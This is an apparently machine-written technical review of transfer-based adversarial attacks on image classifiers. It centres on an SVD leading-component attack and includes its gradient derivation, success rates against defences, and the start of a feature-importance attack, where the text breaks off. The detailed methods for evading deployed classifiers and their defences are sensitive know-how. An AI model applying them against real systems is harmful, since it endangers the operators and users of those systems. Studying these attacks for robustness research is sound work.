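# Singular vector directions for transferable adversarial attacks on neural networks

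## Transfer attacks, feature maps and singular vectors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the alteration is a faint pattern added to the pixels. A person looking at an altered picture of a washing machine still sees a washing machine, but the classifier labels it as something else. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) points out that models misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial alteration.

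Adversarial examples can also fool models other than the one they were made for. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described how models with different architectures and training data often misclassify the same altered image. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation that fools a surrogate model, to which they have full access, and then tries the perturbed image on a target model whose workings they have never seen. Transferability is how often such images fool the target, and it is usually well below the success rate on the surrogate. One proposed way to raise it is to use singular vectors, which pick out the dominant patterns in a matrix.

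### The threat model

A classifier passes pixel values through a series of layers, and the last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Most of the models discussed here sort pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The attacker works with the cross-entropy loss, which for an image $x$ with true class $y$ is

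$$J(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x).$$

The loss is about 0.1 when the model gives the true class a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 when the probability is 10%. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

Nearly all of these studies impose an $\ell_\infty$ limit, $\|x^{*}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. In most of them, $\epsilon$ is 16 on the 0–255 scale, about 6% of the range. Kurakin and colleagues kept to 16 or below because people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if at all.

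Small changes to many inputs can have a large combined effect even when each stays within the limit, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed with a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. The effect grows with the number of inputs while the limit on each stays the same, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs.

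An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and so can compute gradients, and black-box otherwise. Some black-box attacks send the target many queries and learn from the scores or labels it returns. A transfer attack is white-box on the surrogate and black-box on the target, and it needs no queries to the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, describes them as a particular risk to deployed systems for this reason. Most of the attacks here are untargeted, meaning that they succeed if the target predicts any wrong class.

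### Counting success

Papers measure attack success differently. Wang and colleagues report the attack success rate, the share of attacked images that the target misclassifies, and their formula does not exclude images that the target already misclassified before the attack. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, avoided this problem by choosing 1,000 images that all their models classified correctly before the attack. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, use the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

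The choice of metric can change the reported figure considerably. Suppose a target classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly, and the attack makes it fail on 40 of those 80. The other 20 images stay wrong, though the wrong answer changes for 5 of them. The attack success rate is then 60% over all images and 50% over the images that were right at first, while the fooling rate is 45%. The size limit also varies, since Khrulkov and Oseledets allow a change of 10 and the others allow 16. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much safer than comparisons across papers.

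### The base attacks

The simplest gradient attack takes one step. For each pixel value, the gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every pixel by the full allowance:

$$x^{*} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)).$$

This would be the best possible step if the loss were a linear function of the image. Over a distance of 16 it generally isn't, so Kurakin and colleagues took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. Their method now goes by the name I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM:

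$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\{\, x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y)) \,\}.$$

The clipping function limits each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per step and took 20 steps for $\epsilon = 16$, so some pixels would exceed the limit without clipping. Dong and colleagues noted that the step size can instead be set to $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ for $T$ steps. With ten steps of 1.6, no pixel can move more than 16 from its original value, and later papers have largely kept these settings. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a closely related method, needs clipping because it starts from a random point near the image, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains.

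Dong and colleagues then added momentum. Their method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The denominator, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, puts gradients from different steps on one scale, since their raw sizes vary a lot. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight past gradients keep. The method reduces to I-FGSM at $\mu = 0$ and weights all past gradients equally at $\mu = 1$, which was close to the best value in the paper's tests.

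Much of the later work keeps such a loop as the base attack and adds a change to the function whose gradient it follows. Input-transformation attacks, for instance, compute the gradient on altered copies of the image so that the perturbation depends less on one exact arrangement of pixels. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) uses copies that are randomly resized and padded.

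### Overfitting to the surrogate

Taking more steps makes an attack stronger against the surrogate but often weaker against other models. The table gives attack success rates in percent, all with a limit of 16. The 2017 rows come from Dong and colleagues, and the 2026 rows come from Wang and colleagues. Inception, ResNet and VGG are families of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. ViT is a vision transformer, a later design that treats an image as a sequence of patches.

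| Surrogate | Target | Year | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | itself | 2017 | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | 2017 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| ResNet-50 | itself | 2026 | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 2026 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT | 2026 | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 |

I-FGSM succeeds much more often than the one-step attack on the surrogate, but less often on every unseen model in the table. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from one to ten, I-FGSM's success rate on other models gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high.

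"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" attributes the poor transfer of iterative attacks to overfitting, since the perturbation is fitted to the surrogate and tested on the target. On the paper's account, two models have similar but not identical decision boundaries around an image, and each model has nearby regions where it alone goes wrong. An attack that greedily increases the surrogate's loss tends to end up in one of these regions. Momentum steadies the direction of the updates, and the paper reports that successive perturbations point in more similar directions under MI-FGSM. It also offers a simpler explanation, that steadier steps produce a perturbation with a larger Euclidean length inside the same per-pixel limit, and the extra length may itself improve transfer. The paper's measurements don't rule this out.

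### From the output to the hidden layers

If attacks transfer poorly because they follow the surrogate's final decision too closely, one remedy is to target a hidden layer instead. Researchers write the classifier as $f(x) = g(h(x))$, where $h$ maps the pixels to a hidden layer and $g$ maps that layer to the logits. The attack then disturbs the output of $h$. Few researchers had tried this when *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (2018) observed that most earlier attacks worked on the softmax output.

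The hope is that the middle of a network contains features that other networks also learn, while the end contains more features specific to that model. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) lends this some support. The depth of the attacked layer had a large effect on transfer, and the best layers separated the classes well without being too closely tied to the surrogate's output. The paper suggests that the best depth may be related to the point where features change from task-specific to model-specific. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) reports that an attacker can choose a near-optimal layer without knowing how well the attack transfers.

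According to *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020), a larger disturbance in the middle layers generally goes with better transfer. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020) found feature-based attacks significantly stronger than output-layer attacks in all three situations it tested.

The direction of a hidden-layer disturbance matters as well as its size. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) compared disturbances that reached about equally far along a chosen guiding direction, and found that those that strayed further to the side of it raised the target's loss less. The gains also depend on the target. The Intermediate Level Attack takes an existing adversarial example and enlarges its effect at one hidden layer. In the 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues, it scored 68.7%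 against VGG-16, compared with 57.9% for MI-FGSM, but it scored lower than MI-FGSM against Inception-v3 (33.4% to 37.4%) and ViT (12.8% to 14.5%). An attacker who works at a hidden layer still has to choose a direction to push in, and singular vectors are one option.

### The singular value decomposition of a feature map

For one image, a convolutional layer outputs a feature map, which is a block of numbers of size $C \times H \times W$. Each of the $C$ channels is an $H \times W$ grid that records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Fusing Logits of Top-1 Decomposed Feature* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) flattens each grid into a single row, giving a matrix $X$ of size $C \times HW$ with one row per channel and one column per position. For example, a layer with 768 channels on a 17 by 17 grid gives a matrix of 768 rows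 and 289 columns.

Any such matrix has a singular value decomposition (SVD):

$$X = U S V^{\top} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad M = \min(C, HW).$$

The singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$ are numbers, the left singular vectors $u_i$ have one entry per channel, and the right singular vectors $v_i$ have one entry per position. All these vectors have length 1, and those within each set are perpendicular to one another. Each term $s_i u_i v_i^{\top}$ is a matrix of rank 1, meaning that its columns are all multiples of a single column. The squares of all the entries of $X$ add up to $s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots$, so term $i$ contributes $s_i^2$ to this sum. The first term, $s_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$, is the leading component, and no other rank-1 matrix is closer to $X$ in squared error.

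A case with two channels and two positions is small enough to check by hand:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 7.2 & 0.4 \\ 4.6 & 7.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s_1 = 10, \quad s_2 = 5.$$

The left vectors are $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $u_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$, and the right vectors are $v_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, -0.8)$. Multiplying out the two terms gives

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 4.8 & 3.6 \\ 6.4 & 4.8 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2.4 & -3.2 \\ -1.8 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

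The first matrix is the leading component. It holds $100/125$, or 80%, of the squared size.

A left vector is a channel pattern, which gives the proportions for mixing channels. Here $u_1$ has three parts of channel 1 to four parts of channel 2, and the leading component has the same ratio at both positions (4.8 to 6.4, and 3.6 to 4.8). A right vector is a position pattern, which gives the strength of the mixture at each position, and $v_1$ is somewhat larger at position 1 than at position 2. The leading component cannot represent a mixture that changes from place to place, so it can get individual activations badly wrong even when it holds most of the squared size. In the example, channel 1 has a value of only 0.4 at position 2, but the leading component has 3.6 there.

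### Two matrices, two kinds of singular vector

The literature also takes singular vectors from a different matrix, the layer's Jacobian. Write $f_i(x)$ for the output of layer $i$. The Jacobian $J_i(x) = \partial f_i / \partial x$ contains the derivative of every activation in that layer with respect to every input pixel. (The symbol is unrelated to the loss $J$.) For a small perturbation $\eta$,

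$$f_i(x + \eta) - f_i(x) \approx J_i(x)\,\eta.$$

The feature map is a layer's output for a given image, and the Jacobian describes how that output changes when the pixels change. The two can differ greatly. If a layer only multiplies its input $x$ by a fixed matrix $A$, its feature map $Ax$ depends on the image and is zero for an all-black one, but its Jacobian is $A$ for every image. A channel stuck at a high constant value would have large values in the feature map but contribute nothing to the Jacobian.

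A right singular vector of the Jacobian has one entry per pixel value, so it is itself a perturbation that the attacker can scale and add to a picture. The singular vectors of a feature map describe channels and positions inside the network. To act on them, an attacker has to run gradients back from the hidden layer to the pixels, usually inside a loop such as MI-FGSM. The two lines of work also measure length differently. The ordinary SVD uses Euclidean length, which fits poorly with a per-pixel limit. Khrulkov and Oseledets therefore compute $(p,q)$-singular vectors, which are the inputs of unit $p$-norm that a matrix stretches most, measured in the $q$-norm. With $p = \infty$, the input obeys the per-pixel limit directly.

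The SVD feature attack of Weng and colleagues passes both a feature map and its leading singular component through the remaining layers of the surrogate model, then attacks the combined logits. Neuron-importance attacks weight each hidden activation by an estimate of its contribution to the true class's score, without decomposing the feature map. Khrulkov and Oseledets use the singular vectors of the Jacobian to build a universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to fool a model on most images.

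They disagree on three questions. The first is why a direction computed inside one network should disrupt another. The second is whether the leading component is the right part of a feature map to use, since the strongest activity in a layer may not be the activity the classification depends on. The third is whether an attack built on the leading component fools more target models than one built on neuron importance, when both use the same surrogate, base attack and images.

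## Attacking through the leading component of the feature map

The SVD feature attack of Weng and colleagues keeps the base attack's loop but changes the loss whose gradient it follows. It raises the cross-entropy of a mixture of two sets of logits, one computed from the full feature map of a middle layer and the other from that map's leading component alone, whereas MI-FGSM uses only the surrogate's own logits. Weng and colleagues assumed that attacking through the leading component would improve transfer. They drew on domain adaptation research, in which components with large singular values generalised best from one kind of image to another, and on Eigen-CAM, a visualisation method that uses the leading singular vector to locate the main object in a picture.

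### The procedure

As before, $h$ maps the pixels to the chosen hidden layer and $g$ maps that layer to the logits. At each step the attacker does the following:

1. Run the current image through $h$ and flatten the output into the matrix $X$.
2. Compute the SVD of $X$ and keep only the leading component, $Z = s_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$.
3. Reshape $Z$ to the layer's original shape and send $X$ and $Z$ separately through the remaining layers, which gives two sets of logits, $X_K = g(X)$ and $Z_K = g(Z)$.
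4. Mix the logits: $X_f = \beta X_K + (1-\beta) Z_K$.
5. Compute the cross-entropy of the mixture for the true class, take its gradient with respect to the pixels, and pass the gradient to the base attack, which updates the image.

Both passes through $g$ use the same weights, so the attacker doesn't need to train anything. The image changes at every step, and $X$ changes with it, so a ten-step attack requires ten decompositions. The method reduces to the base attack at $\beta = 1$ and uses only the leading component at $\beta = 0$. Weng and colleagues set $\beta = 0.5$ in all their main experiments.

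The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $p - e_y$, where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Because the attack mixes the logits instead of adding two losses, it computes a single $p$ from the mixture, and both branches receive the same error $p - e_y$, scaled by $\beta$ and $1-\beta$.

If the full feature map of a two-class classifier puts the true class 8 logits ahead and the leading component leaves the classes level, the mixture puts the true class 4 logits ahead. This gives the true class a probability of 98.2%, so the error is 0.018 for both branches. With two separate losses, the error would be 0.0003 for the full map and 0.5 for the leading component, so the leading component would supply nearly all of the gradient. With mixing, the full map still contributes to the gradient even when it is much more confident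 than the leading component.

The attacker also has to choose a layer. Weng and colleagues used Mixed-6e in Inception-v3, the last Inception-B block in Inception-v4, and Mixed-6a in Inception-ResNet-v2. Their choice for ResNet-152 is less clear, because their setup specifies Layer 4 but Layer 3 performed best in their comparison of layers.

At no point does the attacker add a singular vector to the image. The vectors affect the perturbation only by shaping the gradient.

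### How the singular vectors shape the gradient

Consider a small change $\Delta$ in the feature map. Some of it reaches $Z$ and the rest does not. To separate the two, write the change in the singular basis:

$$E_{ij} = u_i^{\top} \Delta\, v_j.$$

The entry $E_{11}$ is the part of the change that follows both the leading channel pattern and the leading position pattern. $E_{12}$ is the part that follows the leading channel pattern and the second position pattern, and $E_{21}$ is the part that follows the second channel pattern and the leading position pattern.

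The leading component can change in three ways, since $s_1$, $u_1$ and $v_1$ can each change. They satisfy $X v_1 = s_1 u_1$ and $X^{\top} u_1 = s_1 v_1$. Differentiating the first equation gives

$$\Delta v_1 + X\, dv_1 = ds_1\, u_1 + s_1\, du_1.$$

Multiplying this by $u_1^{\top}$ leaves $ds_1 = E_{11}$, because a vector of fixed length can only change at right angles to itself. For $j \ge 2$, let $a_j$ be the amount of $u_j$ that enters the leading channel pattern and $b_j$ the amount of $v_j$ that enters the leading position pattern. Multiplying by $u_j^{\top}$, and treating the second equation in the same way with $v_j^{\top}$, gives

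$$s_1 a_j - s_j b_j = E_{j1}, \qquad s_1 b_j - s_j a_j = E_{1j}.$$

The solution of this pair is

$$a_j = \frac{s_1 E_{j1} + s_j E_{1j}}{s_1^2 - s_j^2}, \qquad b_j = \frac{s_1 E_{1j} + s_j E_{j1}}{s_1^2 - s_j^2}.$$

Naumann (2025), in *Derivative of the truncated singular value and eigen decomposition*, derives the general form of these expressions for use in automatic differentiation. Putting the three changes together gives the change in the leading component:

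$$dZ = E_{11}\, u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sum_{j \ge 2} \left( s_1 b_j\, u_1 v_j^{\top} + s_1 a_j\, u_j v_1^{\top} \right).$$

The same result follows from a theorem in *Perturbation expansions and error bounds for the truncated singular value decomposition* (Vu, Chunikhina and Raich, 2020) when the truncation keeps a single component.

So the branch passes $E_{11}$ unchanged. It passes the rest of the leading row and the leading column in mixed and rescaled form, and it blocks every $E_{ij}$ in which both $i$ and $j$ are 2 or more. For the two-by-two example with singular values 10 and 5, the rule is

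$$\begin{pmatrix} E_{11} & E_{12} \\ E_{21} & E_{22} \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} E_{11} & 1.33\,E_{12} + 0.67\,E_{21} \\ 1.33\,E_{21} + 0.67\,E_{12} & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Translating this back to channels and positions shows what happens to a single activation. In the example, channel 1 had a value of 0.4 at position 2. If that value rises by 0.1 and the other three stay fixed, the leading component changes everywhere:

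$$dZ \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.026 & 0.044 \\ -0.008 & 0.026 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An attack needs the reverse calculation, from a gradient at $Z$ to a gradient at $X$. *A Geometric Approach to Dynamical Model-Order Reduction* (Feppon and Lermusiaux, 2017) derives the same derivative geometrically, in a form that shows it is a symmetric linear map. The rule for the forward change therefore also gives the gradient at $X$. In the example, the branch's gradient for channel 1 at position 2 is a weighted sum of the gradients at all four entries of $Z$, with weights of 0.26, 0.44, −0.08 and 0.26. The ordinary branch would use only the gradient at that entry.

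Write $D$ for this rule and $L$ for the loss of the mixture. Let $G_X$ be the gradient obtained by carrying $p - e_y$ back from $X_K$ to $X$, and $G_Z$ the gradient obtained by carrying it back from $Z_K$ to $Z$. The total gradient at the feature map is then

$$\nabla_X L = \beta\, G_X + (1-\beta)\, D(G_Z),$$

and backpropagation from there to the pixels works as in any other attack.

Suppose that $G_X$ and $G_Z$ were equal, with $\beta = 0.5$ and the same singular values as in the example. $E_{11}$ would keep its full weight, while $E_{22}$ would keep half, because only the ordinary branch passes it. $E_{12}$ and $E_{21}$ would together count 1.5 times as much as before if they were equal, and 0.83 times as much if they were equal in size but opposite in sign. With the second term, the attack can still use changes outside the leading row and column, but it favours changes inside them.

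The branch puts its whole gradient into the leading row and column of $E$. In Mixed-6e, where the matrix is 768 by 289, these contain 1,056 of the 221,952 entries, or about 0.5%. In a real network, $G_X$ and $G_Z$ also differ, because the remaining layers are nonlinear and respond differently to $Z$ than to $X$. The branch therefore does more than reweight a gradient the attacker already had.

All of this assumes that the attacker differentiates through the decomposition. Weng and colleagues don't state this outright, but they imply it when they describe updating the image by backpropagation from the mixed logits. They wrote their released code for PyTorch 1.8, which can compute gradients through an SVD. An implementation that held $u_1$ and $v_1$ fixed while $s_1$ varied would pass only $E_{11}$. If it treated all of $Z$ as a constant, the branch would carry no gradient, and $Z$ would affect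 the attack only through the probabilities in $p$.

### When the two largest singular values are close

The formulas divide by $s_1^2 - s_j^2$, so they become unstable as $s_2$ approaches $s_1$. In Feppon and Lermusiaux's form, the branch multiplies the part of the change in which $E_{1j}$ and $E_{j1}$ are equal by $s_1/(s_1 - s_j)$, and the part in which they are opposite by $s_1/(s_1 + s_j)$. With $s_1 = 10$, the first factor is 2 at $s_2 = 5$, 10 at $s_2 = 9$ and 100 at $s_2 = 9.9$. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ cross, the leading component jumps from one pattern to another.

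The same problem arises in other uses of decompositions inside neural networks. *Robust Differentiable SVD* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2021) found that close eigenvalues make the gradients unstable and often lead to poor convergence in training, and proposed a series approximation to the gradient to fix this.

MI-FGSM, a sign-based attack, rescales each gradient and fixes the size of each step, so a huge gradient can't produce a huge step. But it can still make the ordinary branch's contribution negligible. The step then follows whichever pattern is nearly tied with the leading one.

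The two largest singular values, $s_1$ and $s_2$, are probably rarely close in a layer such as Mixed-6e. The layer's activations come from a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the activation matrix has no negative entries. The leading singular vectors of such a matrix can always be chosen without negative entries too. The leading component therefore tends to resemble the layer's average activity, which is often much stronger than any single pattern of deviation from it. An exception could be a picture with two equally prominent objects that activate different channels at different positions. Weng and colleagues do not report the gap between $s_1$ and $s_2$ in their experiments.

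The derivative of $Z$ depends only on the gaps between $s_1$ and the other singular values, but a general-purpose SVD routine also divides by the gaps among the smaller ones, so it requires a stricter condition than the mathematics does. According to PyTorch's documentation, gradients through the singular vectors are finite only if no singular value repeats and, for a rectangular matrix, none is zero. For a 768 by 289 matrix, a single position where every channel outputs zero would break the second condition. The documentation includes a similar warning for the older function torch.svd.

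### Results on undefended models

Weng and colleagues tested the method on the ImageNet-compatible dataset, a set of 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The surrogates were Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152. The targets were the same four models plus ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Every attack ran for ten steps with the usual perturbation limit of 16.

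The experiments added the SVD branch to five base attacks: MI-FGSM, DI-FGSM, SI-NI-FGSM, VT-MI-FGSM and S²I-FGSM. DI-FGSM resizes and pads the image at random. SI-NI-FGSM uses progressively darker copies of the image and a form of momentum that computes the gradient one step ahead. VT-MI-FGSM corrects each gradient using 20 sampled points near the image, and S²I-FGSM takes gradients on 20 copies altered in the frequency domain.

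The table gives the average attack success rate, in percent, without and with the SVD branch, over all six models, including the surrogate.

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | DI-FGSM | S²I-FGSM | SI-NI-FGSM | VT-MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 54.5 → 58.2 | 48.5 → 52.0 | 63.2 → 69.5 | 76.8 → 79.8 | 72.8 → 78.7 |
| Inception-v4 | 56.6 → 58.9 | 46.8 → 50.2 | 63.6 → 68.1 | 81.6 → 83.2 | 74.1 → 78.6 |
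| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 58.9 → 65.9 | 53.1 → 58.2 | 70.1 → 73.6 | 84.1 → 88.0 | 77.0 → 84.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 70.3 → 74.1 | 70.4 → 73.8 | 79.1 → 81.5 | 85.1 → 87.0 | 82.5 → 86.4 |

All 20 averages rise, by a mean of 4.1 points. The smallest gain is 1.6 points, for SI-NI-FGSM on Inception-v4, and the largest is 7.6, for VT-MI-FGSM on Inception-ResNet-v2.

These averages understate the improvement in transfer because they include the surrogate, where nearly every attack already succeeds almost 100% of the time and has little room to improve. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average success rate on the five unseen models rises from 45.4% to 49.9% for MI-FGSM and from 67.3% to 74.5% for VT-MI-FGSM.

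The success rate rises in all 100 comparisons, which cover four surrogates, five base attacks and five unseen targets. The largest rise is 11.3 points, from 60.2% to 71.5%, for MI-FGSM images crafted on Inception-ResNet-v2 and tested on Inception-v3. The smallest is 0.6 points, from 95.3% to 95.9%, for SI-NI-FGSM images crafted on ResNet-152 and tested on the closely related ResNet-101, where the success rate was already close to 100%.

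With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could account for part of a 2-point gain against a single target. Chance is unlikely to explain why the success rate rose in all 100 comparisons, even though they share the same images. Weng and colleagues report no repeated runs, which would have been useful because several of the base attacks involve random choices.

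Tuning is a more serious concern, because the layer and the value of $\beta$ used for Inception-v3 are the ones that transferred best in Weng and colleagues' tests on unseen models. A real attacker can't test settings on the target beforehand and might choose worse ones. The targets are also similar to the surrogates, since all six are convolutional networks from the Inception and ResNet families or a hybrid of the two. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method transfers to vision transformers, which resisted most of the attacks in the 2026 benchmark.

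The SVD branch helps less than a good choice of base attack. On Inception-v3, replacing MI-FGSM with SI-NI-FGSM raises the six-model average by 22.3 points, while adding the branch to MI-FGSM raises it by 3.7. An attacker can do both, and the branch still adds 3 points on top of SI-NI-FGSM.

Weng and colleagues also checked whether adding the SVD branch damages the image more, using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. For MI-FGSM on Inception-v3, the score was 0.8336 without the branch and 0.8332 with it. Across 11 base attacks, the score changed by no more than 0.002, except in the two that use variance tuning, where it rose by about 0.02. Longer perturbations, which Dong and colleagues suggested may transfer better, are therefore an unlikely source of the branch's gains. SSIM doesn't measure length directly, but a much longer perturbation would normally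 lower it.

### Results against defences

Weng and colleagues then tested the attack against ten defences. Four are adversarially trained models, which were trained on adversarial images as well as clean ones. The others mostly process the image before or during classification. They include JPEG compression, random resizing and padding, a learned denoiser, randomised smoothing (which classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote), and the Neural Representation Purifier (NRP), a network designed to remove the perturbation.

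The researchers attacked these defences with stronger base attacks that combine simpler ones. TI-DIM combines momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing that imitates small shifts of the image. VT-TI-DIM adds variance tuning to TI-DIM, and S²I-TI-DIM adds the frequency-domain copies. The table gives average success rates over the ten defences, in percent, without and with the SVD branch.

| Surrogate | TI-DIM | VT-TI-DIM | S²I-TI-DIM |
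|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 37.8 → 41.4 | 56.2 → 59.7 | 74.1 → 77.5 |
| Inception-v4 | 34.7 → 37.1 | 53.7 → 57.0 | 73.7 → 75.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 40.9 → 48.3 | 58.8 → 68.0 | 76.9 → 83.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 50.5 → 52.8 | 65.1 → 68.9 | 81.8 → 83.2 |

The full experiment included two more base attacks, and the average rose for all 20 pairs of surrogate and base attack. Gains in the average ranged from 1.4 points (S²I-TI-DIM on ResNet-152) to 9.2 (VT-TI-DIM on Inception-ResNet-v2). The largest gain in a single comparison was against JPEG compression, where VT-TI-DIM on Inception-ResNet-v2 rose from 72.6% to 84.7%.

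The results are slightly less uniform than on undefended models, because adding the SVD branch lowered the success rate in 4 of 200 cases. Three of these drops were against the purifier NRP, and none of the three exceeded 1.5 percentage points. The fourth was from 62.2% to 57.5%, against random resizing and padding, with a base attack that blends in parts of other images. NRP was also among the hardest defences to beat. With TI-DIM on Inception-v3, the success rate against it was 24.9% without the SVD branch and 24.3% with it.

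The average gain is largest with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, at 5.4 points on undefended models and 6.4 against defences, compared with 2.4 to 4.5 for the other three surrogates. Weng and colleagues don't explain why. The layer they chose in that network may suit the method unusually well, or the network's leading component may be more similar to those of other models. These experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

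Weng and colleagues conclude from the defence results that the leading component contributes significantly to the final prediction and that existing defences don't use it. The results support only the narrower claim that adding the branch produces images that get past these defences somewhat more often. An attack can improve by following a second, different gradient even if the target's prediction doesn't depend mainly on the leading component.

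### The journal version and later uses of the leading component

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Logits Mixup With Dominant Decomposed Feature* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is a journal version by the same five researchers, published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in September 2024. Its abstract describes the same method as in 2023, but calls the leading component the dominant decomposed feature. It again claims better transfer to normally trained networks and to defences.

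*Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) uses the same component differently in targeted attacks, which try to make the target model predict one particular wrong class. Its method mixes features of clean images into the computation while optimising the perturbation, and it first removes the rank-1 part of those features to reduce the influence of the surrogate. Weng and colleagues keep the rank-1 part because they expect it to generalise. The two choices don't contradict each other, because Weng and colleagues apply the SVD to the features of the image under attack rather than to clean features that are mixed in.

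Weng and colleagues also suggested that defenders might build more robust models by preserving the clean image's leading singular vectors. *Defending Against Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks Using SVD-Driven Feature Evolution* uses the decomposition in an add-on module for image classifiers. The module splits an adversarial example into singular-value features, joins them along the channel dimension, and then reconstructs and reweights them.

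## Weighting neurons by their importance to the output

A large activation may not matter to the classifier's decision, because later layers may derive much of the true class's score from a weak activation and none of it from a strong one. For example, a photograph of a cow in a field might strongly activate channels that respond to grass, even if the classifier relies mainly on weaker responses to the horns and muzzle. An attacker who targets the strongest activations would then use the limited pixel changes to disrupt the response to grass.

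*Truly Sparse Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) notes that many papers estimate a hidden unit's importance from its activation, or from its activation times its gradient, and that both estimates can mislead.

Neuron-importance attacks use gradients to estimate which activations support or oppose the true class, then change the image to weaken the supporting activations and strengthen the opposing ones.

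### Disturbing activations by size alone

The Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA), from Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, has the same aim but no such estimates. Write $a_{cp}$ for the clean activation of channel $c$ at position $p$, $\tilde a_{cp}$ for its value in the perturbed image, and $C_p$ for the mean over all channels at position $p$. At each layer, the attack tries to increase

$$\log \big\|\{\tilde a_{cp} : a_{cp} < C_p\}\big\|_2 - \log \big\|\{\tilde a_{cp} : a_{cp} > C_p\}\big\|_2 .$$

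This raises activations that were below the mean in the clean image and lowers those that were above it. The full objective sums these terms over every nonlinearity in the network.

Ganeshan and colleagues treat above-average activations as the ones that support the prediction. They acknowledge that not every high activation does so, but found the approximation usable in practice. They also tried the median and the interquartile mean as the threshold, but the mean across channels worked best.

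FDA corrupts features very effectively. Ganeshan and colleagues used it to make adversarial images against an ordinary Inception-v3 classifier, then gave them to a captioning system built on a fine-tuned copy of that network. The captions' CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human-written captions, fell from 103.2 to 4.9. MI-FGSM images lowered it only to 49.2, and captions for pure noise scored 2.8.

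Fooling an unrelated classifier is harder. In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) made adversarial images on Inception-v3 and tested them on Inception-v4. FDA's images fooled it 42.4% of the time, barely more than MI-FGSM's 41.6%. They appear to have run FDA at a single layer instead of all of them, which may have weakened it.

### The Feature Importance-aware Attack

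Wang, Guo and colleagues replaced FDA's dividing line with a weight for every activation. Their method, the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), calculates the weights from the true class's logit, written $z_y$ below:

1. Make $N$ masked copies of the clean image, $x \odot M_n$. Each entry of the mask $M_n$ is 0 with probability $p_d$ and 1 otherwise, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.
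2. For each copy, compute the gradient of $z_y$ with respect to the chosen feature map.
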